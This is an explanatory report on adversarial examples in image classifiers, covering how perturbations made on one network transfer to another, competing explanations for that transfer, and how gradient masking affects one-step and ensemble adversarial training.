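# Transferability of adversarial examples between neural networks and its use in sequential adversarial training

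## What are transferable adversarial examples, and what is adversarial training?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Most research concerns images. For example, an attacker might shift each pixel's brightness by a few levels, so that a person still sees a stop sign but the network classifies it as a yield sign. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools a second network whose parameters the attacker has never had. Adversarial training is a defence in which engineers repeatedly attack a network during training and supply the correct label for every altered image. Transfer also matters to this defence, because the altered images can be made using a different network, and they are then useful only if they transfer to the network being trained.

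Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces them back to spammers, who added characters to their emails to get past filters, and to Dalvi and colleagues, who modelled attacks as a game between an adversary and a simple statistical classifier. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks had the same weakness, and that one altered image often fooled networks with different architectures or networks trained on different subsets of the data. Their method needed a slow optimisation for every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single gradient computation, which made it practical to generate new attacks throughout training.

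Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs, and networks in the experiments on it usually sort images into 1,000 classes. Many of the networks are residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. This design lets engineers train networks with a hundred or more layers.

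### The limit on the change

Without a limit the attacker's task would be trivial, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would count as a success. The usual limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value. If δ is the perturbation (the altered image minus the original), the attacker must keep

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The symbol on the left is the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute value of any entry in δ, and ε is the perturbation budget. Each pixel value can change by at most ε, and all of them can change by that much at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

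Goodfellow and colleagues justified the limit by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. In practice, researchers allow much larger changes and treat the L-infinity limit more as a convenient standard than as a model of human sight. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) state that this kind of robustness is not an end in itself for security.

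The units of ε cause confusion because some authors use pixel levels from 0 to 255, while others first rescale the image to run from 0 to 1. Dividing ε by 255 converts it from the first scale to the second.

| ε on the 0–255 scale | ε on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 |
| 3.8 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0157 |
| 16 | 0.0627 |
| 76.5 | 0.3 |

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) always uses the 0–255 scale. So does *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017), whose method of training on attacks from an earlier network is the main subject of this report. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which critically re-examines published defences, quotes Na and colleagues' results at a budget of 0.015. That is 3.8 levels, slightly below the budget of 4 in their own experiments.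 Tramèr and colleagues write 16/256 where others write 16/255, but the difference is too small to matter. The budget of 0.3 is used for MNIST, where it is tolerable because the images are nearly pure black and white and a person can still read the digit.

Papers occasionally use neither scale. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated their attack on an ImageNet photograph with ε = 0.007, which is one pixel level after the network's own conversion of the image to real numbers. On the 0–1 scale, one level is about 0.0039.

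### How an attack works

A classifier with parameters θ takes an image x and outputs a score for each class. Its loss L(θ, x, y) is high when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

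$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. FGSM uses only the direction, and moves every pixel value that way by ε, the largest change allowed. The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. The perturbation then changes the loss by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry, which is largest when each change has size ε and the same sign as its gradient entry.

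Small changes add up because images have so many pixels. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an FGSM perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 16/255, the shift is about 1.9. Random noise of the same size shifts the output much less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples made with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale.

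A variant aims at a particular wrong answer. It takes the class that the network considers least likely for the image, y_LL, and moves the image towards it:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss, measured against the wrong label. Na and colleagues call this attack step_ll. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this choice of target because ImageNet contains many near-identical classes. An attack that only raises the loss may make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, whereas the least likely class for a dog might be an airplane. Another advantage of step_ll for training is that it doesn't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images could classify them better than clean ones, apparently because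 it had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

FGSM and step_ll are one-step attacks. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}.$$

Here α is the step size, and the clipping operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. This method, iterative FGSM, recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss where FGSM's single step overshoots. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one pixel level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16. The extra steps make the attack more effective when the attacker has access to the network. On ImageNet, they report error rates of about 63% to 69% for FGSM and above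 99% for the iterative least-likely-class attack.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe iterative FGSM as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. "Projection" is the general term for the clipping step. In their experiments, PGD starts from random points within the budget, whereas iterative FGSM starts from the clean image.

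Tests of these defences also use the Carlini–Wagner attack. It searches for a misclassified image as close to the original as possible, with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so a tester can count how many images need a perturbation larger than some ε.

### From one network to another

All these formulas require the gradient of some network. The attacker computes the altered image on a source network and then applies it to a target network. In a white-box attack, the source and target are the same network, and the attacker has access to its parameters. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's parameters and uses their own network as the source.

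"Black-box" attacks differ widely in how much the attacker knows about the target. In the experiments of Na and colleagues, the source often has the same architecture and training data as the target and differs only in its random starting parameters, which favors the attacker. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed much less knowledge. Their attacker could only submit images to a remote network and read the labels it returned. The attacker begins with a handful of images, such as ten of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute network on the results. The attacker then moves each image a small step along the substitute's gradients to create a new image in a region where the substitute's output is changing. The target labels these new images, the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set, and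 the process repeats a few times. Finally, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target.

A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images made this way. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then reached misclassification rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, with 800 queries. They also showed transfer between different kinds of model, including decision trees. In all three hosted tests, the researchers had set up the target models on their own accounts but could not see their internals. Withholding a network's parameters is therefore a weak protection. Tramèr and colleagues still regard security against black-box attacks as a reasonable goal for deployed systems, and an easier one to reach than white-box security.

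The literature measures transfer in at least three ways. Na and colleagues report the target's accuracy on the attacked images, so a low number means strong transfer. They attacked a 20-layer ResNet with iterative FGSM images generated from another 20-layer ResNet, at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. Both networks were undefended, meaning trained only on clean data. The target classified 2.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The same result can be stated as an error rate of 97.3%, in which case a high number means strong transfer.

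Tramèr and colleagues found that a standard Inception v3, one of a family of Google image classifiers, misclassified 43.8% of ImageNet images with step_ll perturbations generated from Inception v4. That error rate includes mistakes the network would also make on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues measured a clean error rate of 21.6% (78.4% accuracy) for their own standard Inception v3, so about half of the 43.8% would probably occur without an attack.

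A third measure is the fooling rate, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the most popular. It is the fraction of examples fooling the source that also fool the target. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the source, and 200 of those 800 also fool the target. The fooling rate is 25%, although only 20% of the images fool both networks. Converting a fooling rate into an accuracy therefore requires knowing how often the attack fooled the source. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a network still classifies correctly, is more useful for judging a defence.

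### Training against attacks

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner part, the attacker finds the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most for fixed parameters θ. In the outer part, the engineer chooses θ so that this worst-case loss is low on average over the data distribution D. In practice, the engineer alternates between the two. For each batch, they attack the images and then take an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their correct labels.

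The formula is appealing because a worst-case loss close to zero on an image guarantees that no perturbation within the budget fools the network on that image, whatever method an attacker uses. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Training instead uses the perturbation that the chosen attack finds, and the true worst case may be worse.

Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, and no run found a far worse perturbation than the others. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find much worse ones either, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out isolated bad points that such attacks would miss.

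Earlier versions of adversarial training used attacks that required less computation, and kept some clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart, which they recomputed as the network changed. The error rate of their MNIST network on FGSM images at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with step_ll images computed on the current network. They drew ε at random for each one (up to 16 on the 0–255 scale) because training with a fixed ε made the network robust only at that value.

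Goodfellow and colleagues also tested transfer to the adversarially trained network. Its error rate was 19.6% on FGSM images computed on the original network and 17.9% on FGSM images computed on the trained network itself, so an attacker without access to the trained network did slightly better than one with full access. This can happen through gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Here, "defended network" means only a network trained with adversarial examples, and some of these networks are still easy to fool.

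The min-max formula requires perturbations that increase the loss of the network being trained, but it doesn't specify where to compute them. There are three main options.

The most direct way to generate adversarial examples for training is to attack the network being trained, as Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry and their colleagues all did. The attacks then always target the network's current weaknesses. But the parameters θ now affect both the attack and the network's response to it, so with one-step attacks, training can lower the loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network resist it. Iterative attacks are harder to weaken this way, but they need perhaps 20 extra gradient computations per image. When Kurakin and colleagues tried them on ImageNet, they found that the attacks took a lot of computation and saw no benefit.

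In a method they named ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues compute some of the attacks on fixed, undefended networks trained beforehand. Because those networks don't change, the network being trained can't weaken the attacks computed on them. How much it learns from these attacks depends on how well they approximate the worst-case attacks on it.

In this report, sequential adversarial training means any scheme in which one defended network provides attacks or parameters for training a later one. In cascade adversarial training, the version Na and colleagues proposed, iterative FGSM images are computed on a defended network that has already been trained. The next network then trains on those images and on one-step attacks computed on itself. Na and colleagues chose a defended source because, in their experiments, iterative attacks computed on one defended network transferred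 well to another.

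## Why does an attack made on one network fool another?

Two linear classifiers are enough to show how transfer works. Classifiers A and B each take three input values and compute a weighted sum. A's weights are (1, 2, −1), B's are (2, 1, 1), and a positive score is correct. FGSM on A with ε = 0.2 moves every value by 0.2 in the direction that lowers A's score:

$$\delta = -0.2\,\mathrm{sign}(1, 2, -1) = (-0.2,\ -0.2,\ +0.2).$$

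A's score falls by 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. B's score falls by only 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. The change to the third value raises B's score because B's weight on that value is positive and A's is negative.

The attack therefore transfers only if B's margin (its score on the clean input) is below 0.4. On the input (0.1, 0.1, 0), both classifiers score 0.3. The attack takes A to −0.5 and B to −0.1, so both are wrong. On (0.3, 0.1, 0.1), A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.8. The attack still fools A, but B only drops to 0.4 and stays correct. An attacker with B's weights could have lowered B's score by 0.8, so the transferred attack is half as strong as a white-box one and would need twice the ε to lower B's score as much. Transfer can also fail completely, as with a third classifier with weights (1, −1, 1), which would score 0.2 higher after the attack on A.

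### Gradient alignment and margin

The same arithmetic carries over to neural networks through the linear approximation behind FGSM, with the gradient in place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to work out how much a transferred attack raises the target's loss. The result is simplest when the limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation (the L2 norm) instead of the largest pixel change. The best one-step attack then follows the source's gradient, and the target's loss L_T rises by about

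$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_T\|_2\,\cos\varphi ,$$

where φ is the angle between the source's gradient and the target's gradient at that image. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same and cos φ = 1. In the example above, the cosine between (1, 2, −1) and (2, 1, 1) is 3/6, so an L2 attack would also transfer at half strength. The attack succeeds if the rise in loss is large enough to use up the target's margin.

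Two of the factors that Demontis and colleagues identify come from this formula: the size of the target's gradient, which measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and the alignment of the two gradients. Their third factor is how much retraining the source on a fresh sample of data would change its loss. If retraining moves the peaks of the loss, the peak that the attacker climbed is probably specific to that source, and the target may have no similar peak there.

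They tested these ideas on MNIST images of eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each source on 5,900 others, and repeated the experiment ten times. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. For each type, they trained one version with strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the learned function simple) and one with weak regularisation or none. The simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. It was also the better source, even when trained on a fifth of the data. Source-target pairs with better-aligned gradients showed stronger transfer relative to the white-box attack, as the formula predicts. The main results also held for Android malware detection, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious program but not remove any.

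This account has limits. Gradient size can only be compared between classifiers of the same type. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradient to align with, yet attacks made on other classifiers fooled them on MNIST. One tree separated eights from nines by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

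An attacker also can't measure alignment without access to the target. The formula describes average behaviour much better than it predicts individual cases. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici showed in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen target.

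### Nearby decision boundaries

Gradient alignment has difficulty explaining transfer between larger networks. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because the perturbation aligns closely with a model's weight vector. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this on five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and found that the cosine between the gradients of different networks was close to zero for most images. Attacks still transferred well. On 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, attacks computed on the 152-layer ResNet reduced the other four networks' accuracy to between 11% and 19%.

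Part of the answer may be that a cosine close to zero can still reflect meaningful alignment. An ImageNet network typically takes about 150,000 input values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.03 would look negligible in a table but is ten times larger than that. The perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, and at that size even weak alignment can be enough to fool the other network.

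The gradient at the clean image also describes only its immediate surroundings, whereas an attack must cross the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Liu and colleagues plotted the boundaries of five networks for one image of an anemone fish, on the plane through VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The regions that the five networks classified correctly had closely matching outlines, and all five were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

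*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence than a single plane for a single image, because it measured decision boundaries across the whole MNIST test set, though with smaller models. The researchers moved each image in a straight line and measured how far it went before the source model's prediction changed, then did the same for the target model. They moved it towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest image of another class, and towards a random point that the source assigned to another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. Between two undefended neural networks, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction (in L2 distance), and the target's boundary differed by 0.32. The attack allowed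 perturbations of up to 5, so it overshot both. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap only to 0.63.

If two networks' decision boundaries run close together over a wide area, an attacker should have many ways to cross both. Tramèr and colleagues counted these by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each fool the network. Suppose a perturbation along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as the attacker needs. Then any perturbation of the same size with a cosine of at least 1/5 to the gradient is enough, and up to 5² = 25 of these can be at right angles to one another. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 such directions per image fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%.

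This shared space was much smaller for convolutional networks, the type used for most image tasks. The source had 15.18 adversarial directions on average, and only 2.24 transferred to the target. Random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time, but "a large shared subspace" describes the fully connected pair better.

### A bound on transfer

Close boundaries and nearly perpendicular gradients seem to contradict each other. *TRS* (2021) shows how they can coexist. Two boundaries can follow the same overall course while zigzagging so sharply that they are at right angles almost everywhere. Gradients are informative about the course of the boundary only if they change slowly. The paper therefore assumes that both networks are β-smooth, meaning that for any two inputs and any label,

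$$\|\nabla_x L(x_1,y)-\nabla_x L(x_2,y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2 .$$

Take a source F, a target G, and an attack that aims at a chosen wrong label within an L2 budget of ε. Suppose it gets that label from F with probability at least 1 − a. Count a transfer when both networks classify the clean image correctly and both assign the chosen wrong label to the attacked one. *TRS* proves that

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-a)-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+a)+c_F(1-a)}{c_G+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-a)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

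Here η_F and η_G are the networks' error rates on clean images. c_F and c_G each depend on only one network's loss. Each is a difference in loss between the attacked and clean image, corrected by βε²/2 for curvature and divided by the size of the gradient. Only S depends on both networks. It is the lowest cosine similarity between their gradients over all inputs and labels, and the last term approaches zero as S approaches 1.

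The bound's form is more useful than its values. One image with badly matched gradients is enough to make S low. If the attack always works on the source (a = 0) and c_G is negligible, the last term exceeds 1 once S drops below 0.5, and the bound guarantees nothing. The ImageNet networks' gradients are so close to perpendicular that S is far below 0.5.

*TRS* also derives an upper bound on transfer, which implies that transfer must be low between smooth networks with perpendicular gradients. The researchers then trained ensembles, in which several networks classify each image together, with one penalty on similar gradients and another on a lack of smoothness. Transfer between the members fell, and the ensembles withstood eight white-box attacks better than ensembles trained with six earlier methods. Because the researchers changed the two properties deliberately, this is stronger evidence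 that the properties affect transfer than a correlation would be.

### Shared features

Saying that two networks have nearby decision boundaries comes close to restating that attacks transfer between them. It is harder to explain why networks with different starting parameters, and often different architectures, have boundaries in nearly the same places, though the obvious candidate is the training data.

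Tramèr and colleagues made an attack that uses no source network. They averaged all the threes and all the sevens in MNIST separately, then shifted each image along the difference between the two averages towards the wrong class. At an L2 budget of 4, a person could still read the digits.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
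| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They also proved that such a shift must fool a model some of the time if, roughly speaking, the model's internal features preserve the direction between the class averages. The convolutional network didn't meet this condition, and it was the least affected of the four.

Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a counter-example. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model on ordinary images of threes and sevens, and attacks transferred between them at a rate above 60%. They then edited two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in threes and matching signs in sevens. The product of the two pixels then identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model could compute it. Both models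 remained accurate and easy to fool, but attacks no longer transferred in either direction. Fooling the quadratic model meant changing whether the signs matched, which had no effect on the linear one. The data is artificial, but the result shows that transfer depends on the models having learned to use the same features.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general account. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, they define a feature f as any function from images to numbers, scaled to have an average of zero. They compare two quantities:

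$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

A feature is useful but non-robust if it clearly predicts the label on clean images but its predictive value becomes negative after the worst perturbation within the budget. An ear or a tail should survive a small perturbation, while a faint texture common in cat photographs may not. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind of feature. On this account, attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

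Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain predictive information. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong class, and used PGD to make a standard ResNet-50 assign the image to that class. The L2 budget was 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale. Then they relabelled the image with the wrong class. For example, a slightly altered picture of a dog was now labelled "cat", so the whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

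The new network got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, each class always received the label of the next one, so every visible feature pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. A control experiment used perturbations made with an adversarially trained network, and accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with next-class labels. The useful signal therefore came from the attack on the undefended network, not from the relabelling.

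To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the harsher dataset. The architectures that learned most from the ResNet-50's perturbations were also most easily fooled by attacks computed on the ResNet-50. The account predicts this trend, although five architectures provide only limited evidence.

In reply to this work, Gabriel Goh pointed out that in the random-label version, a little of the accuracy can come from robust features that the attack happens to change. This doesn't explain the accuracy in the harsher version, where robust features would lower it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer, and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. His result supports the link between transfer and shared features, but also shows that some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network. *Adversarial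 Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, but transfer only requires both networks to respond to the same pattern, whether or not it is useful.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer theory that places the cause inside the network. It starts from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can exploit this by making many small changes to features unrelated to the correct class or the wrong one, whose side effects add up in favour of the wrong class.

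An attack may transfer between networks because they arrange their features similarly. Researchers tested this with small linear networks that had to squeeze many classes through a narrow layer. Simple algebra gives the best attack on such a network, and the perturbations that PGD found matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. As the researchers made the networks' feature arrangements more similar, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data influence the arrangement, which would explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses.

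This test separates the two theories better than most. In the artificial task, each input value is evidence for exactly one class, and the researchers counted an attack only if the correct class, recomputed after the perturbation, hadn't changed. Part of the attack works through inputs that carry no evidence about either the right class or the wrong one, so that part doesn't require a fragile but predictive feature. However, the 5% to 98% result comes from these artificial networks. For vision transformers trained on real images, Stevinson and colleagues report that attacks have the predicted geometric structure. They present superposition as a sufficient cause of vulnerability that complements earlier explanations.

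Results on larger networks fit both theories. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to an output. Networks trained only on clean data relied on more localised parts of the image than adversarially trained ones, and attacks made on them transferred less widely, except between close relatives such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, which probably learn very similar features. These findings support some form of shared representation, but the shared part could be either a fragile pattern in the data or a side effect of compression.

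### Targeted and untargeted attacks

All of these explanations imply that a specific mistake should be harder to transfer than a mistake of any kind. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet network succeeds if the image lands in any of the 999 wrong classes. A targeted attack has to reach one chosen class, so to transfer, it needs that class, as well as the boundary of the correct class, to lie in a similar place in both networks.

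Untargeted attacks transfer far more often than targeted ones. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks computed on one network with a 100-step optimisation fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted attacks computed on a single network always produced the chosen label on that network, but did so on the others only 0% to 4% of the time. Their maps of the plane around the anemone fish image suggest why. Close to the image, the networks' boundaries matched, and the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Further out, different networks assigned different labels. Each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 classes across the whole plane, so a one-step attack, which can only move along a single line, usually can't reach a chosen class.

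Attacks transfer considerably better when they are made on several networks at once. When Liu and colleagues optimised each image against four networks together, the fifth assigned the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network they held out. Untargeted attacks made this way cut the held-out network's accuracy to 6% or less, with smaller perturbations than single-source attacks needed. They also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Of the images made with four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the chosen target. With VGG-16 as the only source, the figures were 57% and 2%.

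The low rate of targeted transfer seems to conflict with the fragile-features account, in which a perturbation towards "cat" contains real cat features. They are compatible if the shared signal in each image is weak. The signal could be too weak to make an already trained network classify the image as a cat, but strong enough for a new network to learn from when it recurs across tens of thousands of training images.

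### Why stronger attacks can transfer less well

Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative attacks were far more effective than one-step attacks on the source network but transferred somewhat less well. The usual explanation is that iterative attacks overfit to the source. After the first step, an iterative attack follows gradients at points already optimized against the source, and it increasingly exploits irregularities that the target doesn't share. Liu and colleagues found one such irregularity in their plane, a small hole of misclassified points inside the region that VGG-16 classified correctly. The other networks had no such hole, so an attack that ends up there fools only VGG-16.

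The size of the final perturbation also affects whether an attack transfers. Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that searches for adversarial examples only in the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. It fooled the source network on 93% of test images, but only 17% of its adversarial examples transferred, compared with 95% for a one-step gradient attack. The method stops just past the source's decision boundary, which is often not far enough to cross the target's. Iterative FGSM has a milder form of this problem because its steps can partly cancel, so the total change is often smaller than FGSM's.

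When Liu and colleagues compared a one-step attack with their 100-step optimisation at nearly equal perturbation size, the two transferred about equally well from four of the five source networks. From the fifth, GoogLeNet, the one-step attack transferred clearly better, leaving the three ResNets with accuracies of 17% to 25%, compared with 34% to 39% for the optimisation. Perturbation size therefore seems to explain a good part of the one-step advantage, though their optimiser wasn't iterative FGSM and may behave differently.

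Later iterative attacks overcame the disadvantage. Momentum attacks move along a running average of the gradients from all steps so far, which cancels directions that keep reversing and keeps those that persist. Other methods randomly resize the image before each step, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact alignment of pixels. These changes make the attack somewhat less precise on the source network but more likely to work on others. They made iterative attacks the stronger choice against undefended targets and a serious test for defended ones. One proposed reason for their success is that they find flatter regions of the loss, where an adversarial example still works if the loss differs slightly between networks. However, *RobustBlack* (2024), a benchmark of black-box attacks on defended networks, notes conflicting results on whether flatness improves transfer.

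## How well does training against attacks from fixed, undefended networks work?

Ensemble adversarial training was motivated by a network that looked more robust than it was. Kurakin and colleagues had trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet against its own step_ll attacks, with budgets of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. When Tramèr and colleagues tested it, it misclassified 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of step_ll images computed on the network itself, so the attack seemed to do little damage. But step_ll images computed on four other networks, without access to the one under attack, raised the error rate to between 35.2% and 36.3%. An Inception ResNet v2, a larger network that they trained in the same way, also misclassified more transferred images (up to 31.0%) than images from its own attacks (21.4%).

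### How one-step training weakens its own attacks

With FGSM as the attack, adversarial training tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\ x+\delta_\theta(x),\ y)\big], \qquad \delta_\theta(x)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The network can bring this loss close to zero in two ways. It may classify every image within the budget correctly, which is the goal. Or it may develop gradient masking, in which the loss curves so sharply around the clean image that the gradient there gives FGSM a useless direction.

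Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the network misclassifies it if that pixel gets darker by ε but not if it gets brighter by ε. FGSM finds the mistake as long as the loss at the clean value increases as the pixel darkens. Now suppose training adds a tiny bump to the loss, so that at the clean value it increases as the pixel brightens. FGSM then brightens the pixel and misses the mistake. The training loss is low, but the network is as easy to fool as before. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

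To check whether this had happened, they measured how close step_ll came to the worst case on 1,000 test images, using the loss from a strong iterative attack as a stand-in for the true maximum. On average, step_ll reached 19% of that loss on the standard Inception v3 and 7% on the defended one. For Inception ResNet v2, the figure fell from 17% to 8%. For two small convolutional networks on MNIST, attacked with FGSM, it fell from 17% and 25% to zero.

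The defended Inception v3 network's gradients were less informative than the standard network's, as the cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. One-step attacks would also look weak if the loss were flat near the image, which would be a good sign. The measurements rule that out for Inception v3, because the defended network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10).

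Training weakened the perturbations generated from the defended network. Step_ll images from the standard Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while images from the defended Inception v3 gave it 31.1%. If the defended network had just memorised what its own attacks look like, those attacks should have worked about as well on Inception v4 as the standard network's did.

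If the problem is a small region of misleading curvature, an attacker should be able to step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a random first step of size α:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{adv} = x'-(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y_{LL})\big),$$

where z is Gaussian noise and α is half of ε. The attack still uses one gradient and the same total budget, yet the defended Inception v3's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An iterative attack with two gradient steps managed only 58.3%. For this network, then, the gradient at the clean image was a worse guide than a random direction. On the defended Inception ResNet v2 the two-step attack was slightly better than the randomised one (41.6% against 37.5%), so the masking there was less extreme.

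An MNIST network trained on the randomised one-step attack to fix this weakness classified over 90% of that attack's images correctly, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Taking the attacks out of the network's control

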